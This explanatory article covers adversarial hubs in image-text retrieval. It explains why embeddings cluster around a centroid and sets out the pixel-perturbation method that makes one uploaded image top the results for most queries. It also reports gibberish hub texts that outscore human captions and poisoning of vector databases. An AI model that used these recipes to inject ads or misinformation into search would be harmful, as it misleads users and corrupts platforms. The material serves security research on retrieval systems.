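# Adversarial hub images in cross-modal retrieval

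## Image search by text, and the hubs that arise in it naturally

Cross-modal retrieval is search in which the query and the results are different kinds of data, as when a user types a sentence and gets back photographs, videos or sounds. In most current systems, a trained neural network called an encoder turns each image into a vector of several hundred numbers, its embedding. A companion encoder turns each sentence into a vector of the same length, and the system returns the images whose embeddings are nearest to the sentence's.

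A known defect of search by nearness is that a few images tend to lie near many queries, including unrelated ones, so they come up repeatedly. Researchers call these images hubs. Most hubs arise by accident from the data. An attacker creates an adversarial hub by altering an image, often too slightly for a viewer to mind, so that it comes up for thousands of unrelated searches.

### How the search works

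Much of the research on the subject uses CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, or models that build on it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. Each step of this contrastive training takes a batch of N matching pairs and compares every image with every text. Of the N² possible pairings, N are right and N² − N are wrong, and both encoders are adjusted so that the right ones score higher and the wrong ones lower. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step involved more than a billion wrong pairings.

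The score is the cosine similarity, that is, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles. Write s_ij for the cosine similarity of image i and text j. The penalty for image i is then

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / (exp(s_i1 / τ) + … + exp(s_iN / τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a number that training adjusts along with the encoders. The fraction approaches 1, and the penalty 0, when the image's own text scores far above the other N − 1 texts. The same penalty applies the other way round, to each text over all N images, and the loss is the average of the two halves.

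The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so a picture and its caption only have to be closer to each other than to the alternatives, and can still be far apart. In practice, images and texts settle in separate regions of the shared space. Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, and others before them call this separation the modality gap.

Once the encoders exist, searching takes little compute. The operator runs every image in the collection, called the gallery, through the image encoder once and stores the embeddings. When a query arrives, the system embeds it with the text encoder, ranks the stored images by their cosine similarity to it and returns the k highest-ranked images, the top k. In *MINER*, Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026) call this two-encoder design the dominant one and name CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as examples. The design is convenient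 because the operator can reuse each image's embedding for all queries, but this means that a single vector has to serve every query anyone types. The system also ranks the gallery afresh for each query, so it does not detect when the same image comes first for many of them.

### Counting how often an image comes up

The standard measure of this is the k-occurrence count N_k(x), the number of queries whose top k results contain the item x. Dividing it by the number of queries gives the hub rate of x. The table below is an invented example with five queries, five photographs and k = 2. A 1 means the photograph is in the top 2 for that query.

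| Query | Bus | Cake | Surfer | Dog | Foggy street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red bus at a stop" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "a birthday cake" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "a man on a surfboard" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "a dog asleep on a sofa" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "a child eating dessert" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **N_2** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Hub rate** | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Each row contains two 1s because each query returns two photographs. The counts in the bottom rows therefore add up to 2 × 5 = 10, an average of 2 per photograph, whatever the encoder does. An even spread would give every photograph a count of 2, but here the foggy street has 5 and the dog has none, even though one of the queries describes the dog. Because the total is fixed, when a hub appears in more results, other images appear in fewer.

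The average count is k times the number of queries, divided by the size of the gallery, and the average hub rate is k divided by the size of the gallery. A hub rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and the gallery size. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which concerns document stores that feed language models, gives an expected rate of 2–5% for a normal document and 20–50% or more for an adversarial hub. With k = 10, an average of 2–5% implies a gallery of 200 to 500 items. In a gallery of 5,000 images, the average is 0.2%, so an image with a rate of 2% comes up ten times as often as the average image.

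### Hubs without an attacker

Engineers working on music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification reported hubs well before anyone had explained them, and each field treated them as its own nuisance. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) argued that these were all one phenomenon, inherent to high-dimensional data. In their simplest experiment, they drew 10,000 random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is 5 in all three cases, but the counts became more skewed as the number of dimensions increased. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive when a few points have very high counts. For uniformly distributed points and straight-line distance, it rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.5 in twenty and 5.4 in a hundred. For normally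 distributed points, it reached 19.2.

Real data showed a similar but weaker effect. Across 50 data sets, the rank correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness was 0.62. It rose to 0.80 when they used an estimate of the intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. They also described antihubs, points that appear in hardly any other point's list of neighbours (the dog, in the table above). In the simulations, the effect was absent only for cosine similarity on normally distributed points. Image search also uses cosine similarity, but they did not expect to meet such data often in practice, and hubs do arise in embeddings of images and words.

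A few years later, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) provided evidence for images and words in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*. They fitted a linear map from image vectors to word vectors, so that the word nearest to a mapped image could serve as its label. They then counted how many of the queries' lists of twenty nearest neighbours each word appeared in, adapting the earlier count to queries and searched items that form separate sets, as in image search. No word appeared in more than 35 lists when they searched with the true word vectors of the test labels, but the worst hub appeared in 190 when they searched with the mapped image vectors. Hubness also increased in translation between languages, where the string "11/09/2002" was among the twenty nearest Italian "words" for 110 different English ones and was the nearest of all to "backwardness". The paper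 left open why mapping from one space into another made hubness much worse.

Their map was a simple regression, but joint training on millions of pairs has not cured the problem. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2022), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, plotted how often each video came up in four leading systems that search videos by text, and tested one of them on four further data sets. In every plot, a few videos came up extremely often and others never did. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, counted how often each image appeared in CLIP's top 15 results for text queries, and found a very long tail. Using similarity between captions as a stand-in for relevance, they also found that relevant images mostly had modest counts, while the very high counts belonged largely to irrelevant images. A high count is therefore not a sign that an image suits many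 searches.

Alquwayfili and colleagues report figures for SigLIP 2, a recent model, on 8,231 queries and 3,248 photographs of cluttered scenes, with k = 10. Their scores combine the similarity of the whole image with that of its best-matching crop, so they differ slightly from those of a plain search. The average photograph is in the top 10 for about 25 queries. The worst hub is in the top 10 for 212, which is eight times the average but only 2.6% of the queries. 1.6% of the photographs are in no query's top 10.

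### The test bed and its two measures

Most experiments on adversarial hubs use MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The usual test set has 5,000 images, which form the gallery, and five captions per image, which serve as 25,000 queries. Only the image a caption was written for counts as a correct result.

Recall at k, or R@k, is the percentage of captions whose own image is in the top k. Median rank is the median, over all captions, of the correct image's position in the full ranking; 1 is the best possible value. Guessing would give an R@1 of 0.02% and a median rank of about 2,500. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports results with an untouched gallery. ImageBind, an encoder that handles six kinds of input, had an R@1 of 48.4%, an R@10 of 81.0% and a median rank of 2. For AudioCLIP, which handles three, the figures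 were 18.8%, 50.7% and 10.

Both measures can also be applied to a hub, but scores that would be good for relevant images are then bad for the user. The hub's R@k is its hub rate, the percentage of queries for which it is in the top k. A median rank of 1 means that the hub comes first for at least half of all queries. At k = 1, the hub and the correct image compete for a single place, so their R@k percentages cannot add up to more than 100 (leaving aside the few captions that really describe the hub). At k = 10, the hub takes only one of the ten places, so both percentages can be close to 100. A high R@10 for relevant images is therefore no evidence that a gallery is free of hubs.

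Natural hubs do some harm on this test bed even without an attack. Alomari and colleagues found that when OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP ranks a wrong image first for a caption, that image is a hub 41% of the time. The median over 21 CLIP models is 28%. Some of these misses would not matter to a user, since a caption may fit several pictures. When Alquwayfili and colleagues checked 200 captions from their own benchmark by hand, 37% also fully fitted another highly ranked image. That benchmark has machine-written captions and crowded scenes, so the 37% does not apply directly to COCO, but it is a reason to treat the 41% as an upper estimate of real errors.

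The damage from natural hubs is also spread over many images. The strongest natural hub that Zhang and colleagues found on COCO with ImageBind was the top result for 102 of the 25,000 captions, compared with an average of 5 per image. A hub they made deliberately was the top result for more than 21,000.

### Hubs made on purpose

The attacker in these experiments can add one image to the gallery, as anyone can on a site that hosts users' posts or product listings, but cannot change the encoder, the queries or the images already there. A real attacker could upload several hubs, but Zhang and colleagues allow only one because that makes the task harder.

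The attacker may want that image to be a universal hub or a concept-specific one. A universal hub targets all queries, and its success is measured by the share of total traffic it captures. A concept-specific hub targets queries on one subject, so it should come up in searches for cars, for example, but not in searches for food or houses. It reaches fewer people, but they are the people a car dealer would pay to reach, and it is much less conspicuous than an image that comes up everywhere.

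Zhang and colleagues also distinguish hubs by content. Some carry a message, such as an advertisement, spam or misinformation, and the attacker can change each pixel only slightly if the message is to survive. Others are meaningless and serve only to push useful results down the list, which amounts to a denial of service. The attacker can alter these images without limit, which makes the hubs stronger but easier for a person to spot. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on hubs with a message because they consider these profitable. They cite the music industry, where people already manipulate streaming platforms into playing particular tracks.

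## Why one point can be close to most queries

A universal hub has to lie near thousands of largely unrelated captions. This is possible because caption embeddings point partly in the same direction, so an image embedding that points that way is moderately close to every one of them. That is often enough to rank first, because current encoders place an image only moderately close to its own caption.

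### The average cosine with a set of queries

Take n queries and scale each embedding to length one, which changes no cosine similarity. Call the results q_1 to q_n. The cosine between two vectors of length one is their dot product (multiply them number by number and add up the products). If h is the embedding of a possible hub, also of length one, its average cosine with the queries is

(h·q_1 + … + h·q_n) / n = h·m

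where m, the centroid, is the average of q_1 to q_n. The n separate comparisons reduce to a single comparison with m. Since h has length one, h·m equals the length of m, written |m|, times the cosine of the angle between h and m. No h can therefore have an average cosine above |m|, and only a vector that points exactly along m reaches it.

*One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) derives the same result and extends it to two other common scores. If a system ranks by squared Euclidean distance, the ideal hub is the average of the embeddings. If it ranks by unnormalized dot product, the ideal hub points in the direction of that average, and its score increases with its length.

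How high the ceiling |m| lies depends on how alike the queries are. Multiplying m by itself gives

|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × a

where a is the average cosine between two different queries. If the queries are mutually unrelated, in the sense that their embeddings stand at right angles, a is 0 and |m| is 1/√n. The ceiling is then 0.32 for ten queries, 0.10 for a hundred and 0.006 for 25,000, so no vector can be close to all of them. If a is positive, the first term still fades as n grows but the second remains, and |m| settles at √a however many queries there are.

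Real captions behave in the second way. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that CLIP's text and image embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred on the origin. They link the offset to captions about common subjects. A training batch often contains several pictures that fit such a caption, yet training counts all but one as wrong. An off-centre shell lets the encoders place items according to the uncertainty this creates. Whatever the cause, vectors on an off-centre shell share a direction, and their centroid has a substantial length.

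### What the figures for ImageBind imply

Zhang and colleagues measured the relevant averages for ImageBind:

| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A caption and another caption | 0.219 |
| An image and another image | 0.292 |
| An image and a random caption | 0.014 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The centroid of the captions and a caption | 0.454 |
| A hub image and a caption | 0.392 |

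With a = 0.219, the ceiling should be near √0.219, or 0.47. The measured value is 0.454, and the small difference may come from sampling, since 0.219 is the average cosine between a random text and the others. The same formula suggests why an attacker needs few example queries. The centroid of 100 random captions should have a cosine of about 0.98 with the centroid of all 25,000, so aiming at either is nearly the same.

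The hub image's average similarity to the queries is 0.392. Dividing this by 0.454, the highest possible average, gives the image's cosine with the centroid, about 0.86, which is an angle of 30 degrees. The attacker's optimisation, which alters pixels to move the image's embedding towards the centroid, leaves the embedding well short of it, but the image still reaches 86% of the highest possible average. The same division for an ordinary image, 0.014 / 0.454, gives a cosine of only 0.03.

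Zhang and colleagues explain the hub's success by comparing its average similarity to a caption, 0.392, with the average similarity between a caption and its own image, 0.311. This is most of the explanation, but to rank first for a caption, the hub has to beat every gallery image, not only the correct one. For more than half of the captions, another gallery image scores higher than the correct one. The average score to beat is therefore above 0.311, but we can't calculate how far above from these averages.

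Averages also hide how scores vary from caption to caption. Suppose the best gallery image scores 0.30 for half the captions and 0.50 for the other half. A hub that always scores 0.39 has a lower average than the best gallery images' 0.40, yet it comes first for half the captions. If the best gallery image always scored 0.40, the same hub would never come first. Experiments show that ImageBind's hub comes first for about 85% of captions, a result that the averages make plausible but do not prove. Zhang and colleagues also found that some images they optimised on other encoders moved towards the centroid in the target encoder, but not far enough to become the nearest image for many captions.

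### The modality gap

The modality gap shows most clearly in the average cosine between an image and a random caption, which is 0.014. Two unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.292, nearly as high as the 0.311 between an image and its own caption. The centroids of the images and the captions are also almost at right angles. The image centroid has a length of about √0.292 = 0.54, and the caption centroid has a length of about 0.47. Their dot product is the average cosine over all image–caption pairs, 0.014, so the cosine between the centroids is about 0.06.

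Training can leave such a gap open if all images share one fixed component and all texts share another, both at right angles to the parts that carry the content. The two components then add the same constant to every image–text score, and the constant cancels out of the penalty. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, minimising the contrastive loss leads to this arrangement, with a single gap vector at right angles to the embeddings.

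Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews their explanations. One group attributes the gap to the narrow cones in which untrained encoders already place images and texts, and to how optimisation proceeds. Another group found by experiment that neither the starting point nor differences between image and text data explain it. Moving the image and text embeddings closer together by hand has also been found to increase the loss, which suggests that training at low temperatures settles in a local minimum.

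For a hub, the cause of the gap matters less than how it affects competition between images. A component that every image shares cannot change the ranking for a caption, but an image that has the captions' shared component instead gains on every caption. Ordinary gallery images have almost none of that component (their cosine with the centroid is 0.03), so they barely compete with the hub on it. Nearly all of the correct image's 0.311 comes from what is particular to its caption, while the hub's 0.392 comes from what the captions have in common.

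The hub loses much of this advantage when the queries are images. Its target is then the centroid of the images, and gallery images already point partly in that direction. The hub's highest possible average similarity to the queries rises to about 0.54, but an average gallery image already scores 0.292, compared with 0.014 for text queries. The hub's average can therefore exceed an ordinary image's by at most about 0.25, compared with 0.44 for text queries.

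Zhang and colleagues conjecture that image-to-image search resisted their attack better because embeddings cluster by modality. With ImageBind, a hub came first for 5.5% of image queries, compared with 85.1% of captions. The image queries were bird photographs and the gallery held only 200 items, so the comparison is not a clean test of the conjecture. However, a smaller gallery should have made the attack easier, so its size does not explain the lower figure.

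### A text that scores as high as human captions

If this geometric explanation is right, the attack should also work in the opposite direction, with a text that sits among the images. Deguchi and colleagues searched for a text whose embedding was close to the centroid of 5,000 COCO validation images. Text is harder to optimize than an image because words cannot change by small amounts, so they trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, had it write 4,096 candidates from the centroid and kept the best. They improved this text by replacing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping several good versions at each step. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the search took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors and produced a 23-token text that begins "today color photo" and continues as gibberish.

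Deguchi and colleagues scored the hub text, which is gibberish, with CLIPScore, an automatic measure of caption quality. CLIPScore is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between caption and image, with negative values set to zero. Over the COCO test images, the hub text averaged 0.842 and human captions 0.759, which correspond to cosines of about 0.34 and 0.30. The hub text scored higher than the human caption for 78.6% of the images. They repeated the search for nine other CLIP-type encoders, and in all ten cases the hub text had a higher average than the human captions. The share of images on which it scored higher ranged from 52.1% to 90.0%, and was highest for a model whose scores agree well with human judgement.

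The result weakens on unfamiliar images, evidently because different collections have slightly different centroids. On nocaps, a collection of captioned images that the search did not use, the hub text had the higher average for only five of the ten encoders, and its win rate ranged from 35.4% to 71.1%.

The same text also shows that beating the best item in a gallery is much harder than beating a single correct one. When Deguchi and colleagues added the text to the captions that a system searches by image, the share of COCO images with a correct caption in first place fell from 50.5% to 44.2% for ViT-B/32. The text outscored the human caption for 78.6% of images but displaced a correct first result for only 6.3% of images. The largest drop, from 70.4% to 41.1%, was for the encoder with the 90.0% win rate. Adding a randomly chosen caption instead made no difference.

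A three-dimensional plot of the embeddings at each stage of the search shows the text leaving the cluster of captions and moving towards the middle of the cluster of images. The plot is weak evidence alone because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to three, but it fits the scores. The search also found a hub text for SigLIP 2, which is trained with a different loss from CLIP's. That text lowered the share of images with a correct caption in first place from 69.4% to 54.2%, so the weakness does not depend on CLIP's particular loss.

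### When the centre is nearer than any stored vector

The modality gap helps the attacker, but even without it, a vector near the centre of a group is more likely to be retrieved. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied databases that hold only text embeddings and showed that vectors planted near the centre appear in the results of many unrelated searches. They explain this with a theorem about when a stored vector is closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector.

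The theorem assumes that the n stored vectors are random draws from a single normal distribution. The distribution may be wider in some directions than in others. Write λ_1 to λ_d for its variances along its d principal directions, V for their sum, S for the sum of their squares and L for the largest of them. The effective dimension is

d_eff = V² / S

The effective dimension of a set of d-dimensional vectors equals d if all the variances are equal, and approaches 1 if a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation. It therefore measures how many directions the vectors vary substantially in.

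The proof has three steps:

1. The squared distance from a vector to the centroid averages slightly less than V. A standard bound on random fluctuations shows that it is unlikely to be much more.
2. The squared distance between two stored vectors averages 2V, because both of them vary. The same kind of bound shows that it is unlikely to be much less, but the bound now has to hold for all n − 1 other vectors at once, which costs a term that grows with the logarithm of n.
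3. If the lower bound from the second step exceeds the upper bound from the first, the centroid is closer than every other vector.

If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, the exact condition is

2 (V − 2√(S·t₂)) > (1 − 1/n) (V + 2√(S·t₁) + 2L·t₁)

with t₁ = log(2/δ) and t₂ = log(2(n − 1)/δ). Roughly, the effective dimension has to be large compared with log(n/δ), and V/L has to be large compared with log(1/δ), so that no single direction dominates. A logarithm grows slowly, so a database has to become enormous before it fills a space with hundreds of effective dimensions.

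Li and colleagues checked the condition for a million vectors of 768 dimensions, using variances they estimated from real text embeddings. The left side came to 1.83 and the right side to 1.70, so the condition holds. Their estimates imply an effective dimension of about 590.

In such a distribution the centre is also nearly empty. Squared distances to the centroid typically vary by a fraction √(2/d_eff) of their average, here about 6%, so hardly any vector comes close to the centre by chance. Li and colleagues found the same emptiness in real text embeddings, around the centroid of a whole database and around the centroids of clusters within it. Deliberate hubs are much stronger than natural ones partly because an attacker can place a vector in the middle, while a natural hub can be only somewhat more central than its neighbours.

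A test of the theory on real data used documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection, embedded with three text encoders. It measured the hubness probability, the share of vectors for which the centroid is nearer than any stored vector. By straight-line distance, this probability was 0.99 in small databases but fell to between 0.39 and 0.66 in databases of 100,000 documents. The pattern was nearly the same for search queries that had not been used to compute the centroid.

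The decline is much steeper than the theorem suggests. The probability should be at least 90% for a million vectors under the theorem's condition, but the measured values are far below that in a database a tenth of the size. The most likely reason is that the theorem assumes a single normal distribution. Real documents fall into topics, and a document on a crowded topic has much closer neighbours than it would if documents were drawn at random from one broad distribution. When Li and colleagues divided the database into clusters of about 100 vectors and used each cluster's own centroid, the probability stayed above 0.84 at every database size, because each centroid only had to be closer than the vectors in its own cluster.

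Cosine similarity reduces the effect but does not remove it. With cluster centroids, the probability was still above 0.74. The ImageBind captions show why. The average squared distance from a caption to the centroid is 1 − 0.219 = 0.78, and between two captions it is 2 − 2 × 0.219 = 1.56, exactly twice as much, as in the proof. But cosine similarity ignores length, which has the same effect as stretching the centroid from length 0.47 to length 1. This raises its average squared distance from the captions to 1.06, which is still less than the 1.56 between two captions.

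The theorem does not apply directly to image search, because it assumes the query and its rivals come from the same distribution. In text-to-image search the average rival is further away, at a squared distance of 1.97, which favours the hub. However, the correct image is nearer than any random draw would be, and the theorem does not account for matching pairs.

### Whether closing the gap would help

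The gap gives a hub much of its advantage over ordinary images, so an obvious remedy is to close it. The simplest method computes the vector g from the average text embedding to the average image embedding, then subtracts αg from every image embedding and adds αg to every text embedding, so that the two averages meet at α = 0.5. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classification, where CLIP labels a picture with the class name whose embedding is nearest. Across ten data sets, the gap shrank steadily as α increased, but accuracy rose at first and then fell.

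They attribute the fall to an uneven change in scores. Before the vectors are scaled back to length one, the only part of an image's score change that differs between classes is −α g·t_c, where t_c is the text embedding of class c. This term doesn't depend on the image, so some classes receive a larger bonus than others on every image. At α = 0.5, the rank correlation between a class's bonus and the number of images assigned to it averaged 0.74.

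Sato and colleagues use the term "prediction hub" for a class that attracts a disproportionate share of the answers. Unlike a hub in retrieval, which an attacker can add to a gallery, a prediction hub is a label on a fixed list, and the correction itself produces it. The fall in accuracy therefore results from closing the gap carelessly and does not show that the gallery has become easier or harder to attack.

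Narrowing the gap need not reduce accuracy. CLIPRefine, which narrows it by further training, maintained or improved accuracy in the same study. Chowers and colleagues moved one modality's embeddings towards the average of the other's after training. Many real models lost no accuracy, and their outputs became less likely to change when the embeddings were disturbed. The two studies may differ mainly in how far they shift the embeddings, since Sato and colleagues also saw gains from moderate correction. Neither study tested an adversarial hub, and resistance to disturbances in general does not guarantee resistance to an image designed to lie near the centroid.

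Closing the modality gap would probably help only partly, judging by the ImageBind figures. Moving the images' average onto the captions' average would raise an ordinary image's average cosine with the captions from 0.014 to about 0.22, which would cut the hub's largest possible lead over it from 0.44 to about 0.24. The captions would still share a direction that a hub could point along. Text-only search has no modality gap, yet in the largest databases Li and colleagues measured, the centroid was still the nearest point for 39% to 66% of the vectors.

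## How a hub image is computed

The centroid of the queries is a point in the embedding space, but an attacker can upload only an image, and the encoder can't turn a vector back into pixels. The attacker therefore has to search for pixels that the encoder maps close to the centroid, while keeping the image close to a picture that carries the attacker's message. Zhang and colleagues do this with a search method that researchers had used for years to make image classifiers err.

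### The two formulas

The attacker begins with a sample of N queries, q_1 to q_N, and embeds them with the text encoder T. The first formula scales each embedding to length one and averages the results to get the centroid c:

c = (1/N) × [ T(q_1)/|T(q_1)| + … + T(q_N)/|T(q_N)| ]

The attacker then picks a starting image x, which may show anything, and looks for a change δ to its pixels. If E is the image encoder, the second formula is

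maximise cos( E(x + δ), c ), subject to |δ_p| ≤ ε for every pixel value p

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 16/255, so each number can change by at most 16, about 6% of the range. They draw 100 captions at random from MS COCO as the sample, start from a randomly chosen gallery image and run the search for 1,000 steps. They repeat the procedure 100 times and report averages.

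Neither formula includes the gallery, so the attacker does not need to know which images the hub will compete with. To make a concept-specific hub, the attacker uses the same method with a sample of queries on one subject. An attacker who lacks the target's encoder can average the second formula over several substitute encoders.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent solves the second formula in many small steps. The gradient of the cosine is a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the cosine rises as that value increases. One pass forward through the encoder and one pass back produce the whole list. Each step then has two parts:

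1. Move every pixel value by a small amount η in the direction that raises the cosine, which is up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
2. Wherever the total change since the start exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.

Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, write the same update for sound recordings. For a hub image it becomes

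δ ← clip_ε( δ + η × sign(gradient of the cosine) )

where "sign" replaces each number in the gradient by +1 or −1, and "clip" performs the projection. The name speaks of descent because programs usually minimise the negative of the cosine, which comes to the same thing.

A small budget can have a large effect because an image has so many values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these encoders, has 150,528. As long as the changes are small, their effects on the cosine roughly add up, so moving every value by ε in its favourable direction raises the cosine by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A viewer sees at most faint noise, since no single value has moved far. This estimate holds only near the image where the gradient was computed, so the method recalculates the gradient at every step. With ImageBind, the search raises an image's cosine with the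 centroid from about 0.03, the figure for an ordinary image, to about 0.86.

### What the centroid saves

As the previous section showed, the average cosine of a vector with the sampled queries is |c| times its cosine with the centroid c. Since |c| does not depend on the image, the image that maximises the cosine with c also maximises the average similarity to the sample. Once the attacker has computed c, the individual queries are no longer needed.

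The saving is in computation. A method that treats the queries one by one calculates a gradient for each of them at every step, which for 100 queries and 1,000 steps makes 100,000 backward passes. Aiming at the centroid takes 1,000. (A programmer could get the same saving by adding up the similarities before the backward pass, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.)

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, tested the effect of averaging query embeddings in an attack on text search. The original program spent most of its time accumulating gradients for query-passage pairs and took about four hours to write one 50-token passage. When they replaced each batch of queries with its average embedding and also improved the batch processing, the time fell to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The faster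 version did better against three of the five encoders and slightly worse against the other two. With a single passage, its results also varied more from run to run. They attribute this partly to using one gradient where the original adds up many, but the two are mathematically equal for the same set of queries, so the cause is probably some other difference between the programs.

Average similarity is a proxy for the attacker's goal of appearing in the top k as often as possible. That count is hard to optimise directly because it depends on the gallery and changes in jumps, so a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves it the same and the gradient is zero. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) start from the probability of appearing in the top k and arrive at the same centroid objective for text. In their tests, passages with a higher average similarity appeared in the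 top results more often, but they note that the vector with the highest average is not guaranteed to appear there most often.

### Why 100 queries are enough

The hub has to work for queries outside the sample. How well it can do so depends on how close the sample's centroid is to an unseen query, and a short calculation gives a good estimate of this.

Let ρ be the average cosine between two different captions, 0.219 for ImageBind. An unseen caption has an average dot product of ρ with each sampled caption, and so with their centroid. By the formula in the previous section, the squared length of the centroid averages 1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the expected cosine between the centroid and an unseen caption:

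ρ / √( 1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ )

This is an approximation, because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio over all possible samples.

| Sampled queries (N) | Expected cosine with an unseen query | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 100% |

The expression under the root equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. The first term comes from what the captions have in common, and the second from what is specific to each sampled caption. With a single caption, the first term is 0.219 and the second is 0.781. The second term shrinks to 0.008 with 100 captions, because the caption-specific parts point in many directions and largely cancel.

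Zhang and colleagues measured the same levelling-off. They made hubs from samples of different sizes and tested each on all 25,000 captions. The hub's R@1 and its average cosine with the captions both rose with sample size at first, then flattened. R@1 reached about 85% with 100 queries, and larger samples added little. The same happened for a hypothetical hub placed exactly on the sample's centroid, so the flattening comes from the sample, as the calculation predicts, and not from the difficulty of moving the pixels. The calculation does not predict the 85% figure, because R@1 also depends on the gallery images' scores.

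The required sample size and the limit both depend on how similar the queries are to one another (ρ), not on the number of queries in the test set or the number of dimensions. At ρ = 0.219, a sample of 33 queries is enough to reach 95% of the limit, while at ρ = 0.02 it would take about 450, and the limit itself would be only 0.14. The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the same kind of queries that users will type. A sample of very different queries would have a different centroid, however large it was.

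### How much the pixels have to change

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget for ImageBind on MS COCO. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the repeated trials.

| Budget ε | Hub's R@1 | Hub's R@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8% ± 10.7 | 96.4% ± 2.4 |
| 16/255 | 85.1% ± 3.1 | 99.0% ± 0.4 |
| 32/255 | 90.5% ± 1.4 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 64/255 | 91.5% ± 1.1 | 99.5% ± 0.2 |

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 adds 22 percentage points to R@1, but doubling it again to 32/255 adds only 5, and going to 64/255 adds only 1 more. The paper concludes that a budget above 16/255 mainly makes the hub easier to notice. Once the image's embedding is close to the centroid, moving it closer gains little. The captions that still don't retrieve the hub first at 64/255 probably match some gallery image unusually well.

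The smallest budget, 8/255, reduces the attack's success much less when success means appearing in the top 10. The hub still appears there for 96.4% of captions, so an attacker who needs only a top-10 place can alter the image less. Results at this budget also vary much more between trials, which suggests that the choice of starting image or sample matters more when pixel values can change only slightly.

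### Other centres, and why a real query makes a poor target

Zhang and colleagues also tried three other ways to define the middle of a set of queries, all at the standard budget. The trimmed centroid, an average that leaves out outlying queries, gave an R@1 of 84.0%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the queries, gave 85.3%. Neither differs meaningfully from the centroid's 85.1%, given standard deviations of more than 3 points. The medoid, the sampled query closest overall to the others, gave only 11.8%, and the hub's median rank worsened from 1 to 44.

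The medoid fails because it is a real query, while the other three centres are averages or similar to averages. A real query keeps everything specific to it, as in the first row of the sample-size table. ImageBind's captions have an average cosine of 0.454 with their own centroid (an angle of about 63 degrees), so a typical caption is far from it. Choosing the most central of 100 captions helps somewhat, but none of them is close to the centroid.

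A rough estimate shows how much this weakens the attack. Suppose the search reaches a cosine similarity of 0.86 with a typical caption, as it does with the centroid. If the rest of the image's embedding contributes nothing, the image's average similarity to other captions is about 0.86 × 0.22 = 0.19. The medoid should do a little better than a typical caption, but 0.19 is well below the averages of 0.311 for a correct image and 0.392 for the hub made from the centroid. An R@1 of 11.8% still means that the hub ranks first for nearly 3,000 captions, many more than any natural hub, because ordinary images have almost no similarity to a random caption.

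### Earlier attacks on images and songs

Parts of the method predate the attack on cross-modal search. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) deals with systems that represent each image or video as a short string of bits and search for similar strings. The attack alters an image so that its string is as close as possible, on average, to the strings of a set of objects with the same label. It represents the set by a single "anchor code", in which each bit takes the value most common at that position among the set's strings. The anchor code serves the same purpose for bit strings as the centroid does for vectors.

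*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) describes a "candidate attack", whose aim is closer to that of a hub image. The attacker alters a stored image to raise or lower its rank for a given set of queries. The paper expresses the desired order as a set of inequalities between distances, so the attack compares items, whereas the centroid objective needs only one cosine similarity.

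Prinz and colleagues explicitly aimed to turn songs into hubs in the recommender of an Austrian music platform to which users can upload songs. The system summarises each song as a normal distribution of sound features and recommends the five songs whose distributions are closest to that of the song being played. For each song they wanted to promote, they found the nearest existing hub and altered the recording to bring its distribution closer to the hub's. They searched for a change that minimised a weighted sum of its size and the distance to the hub, and they clipped the change to a fixed range.

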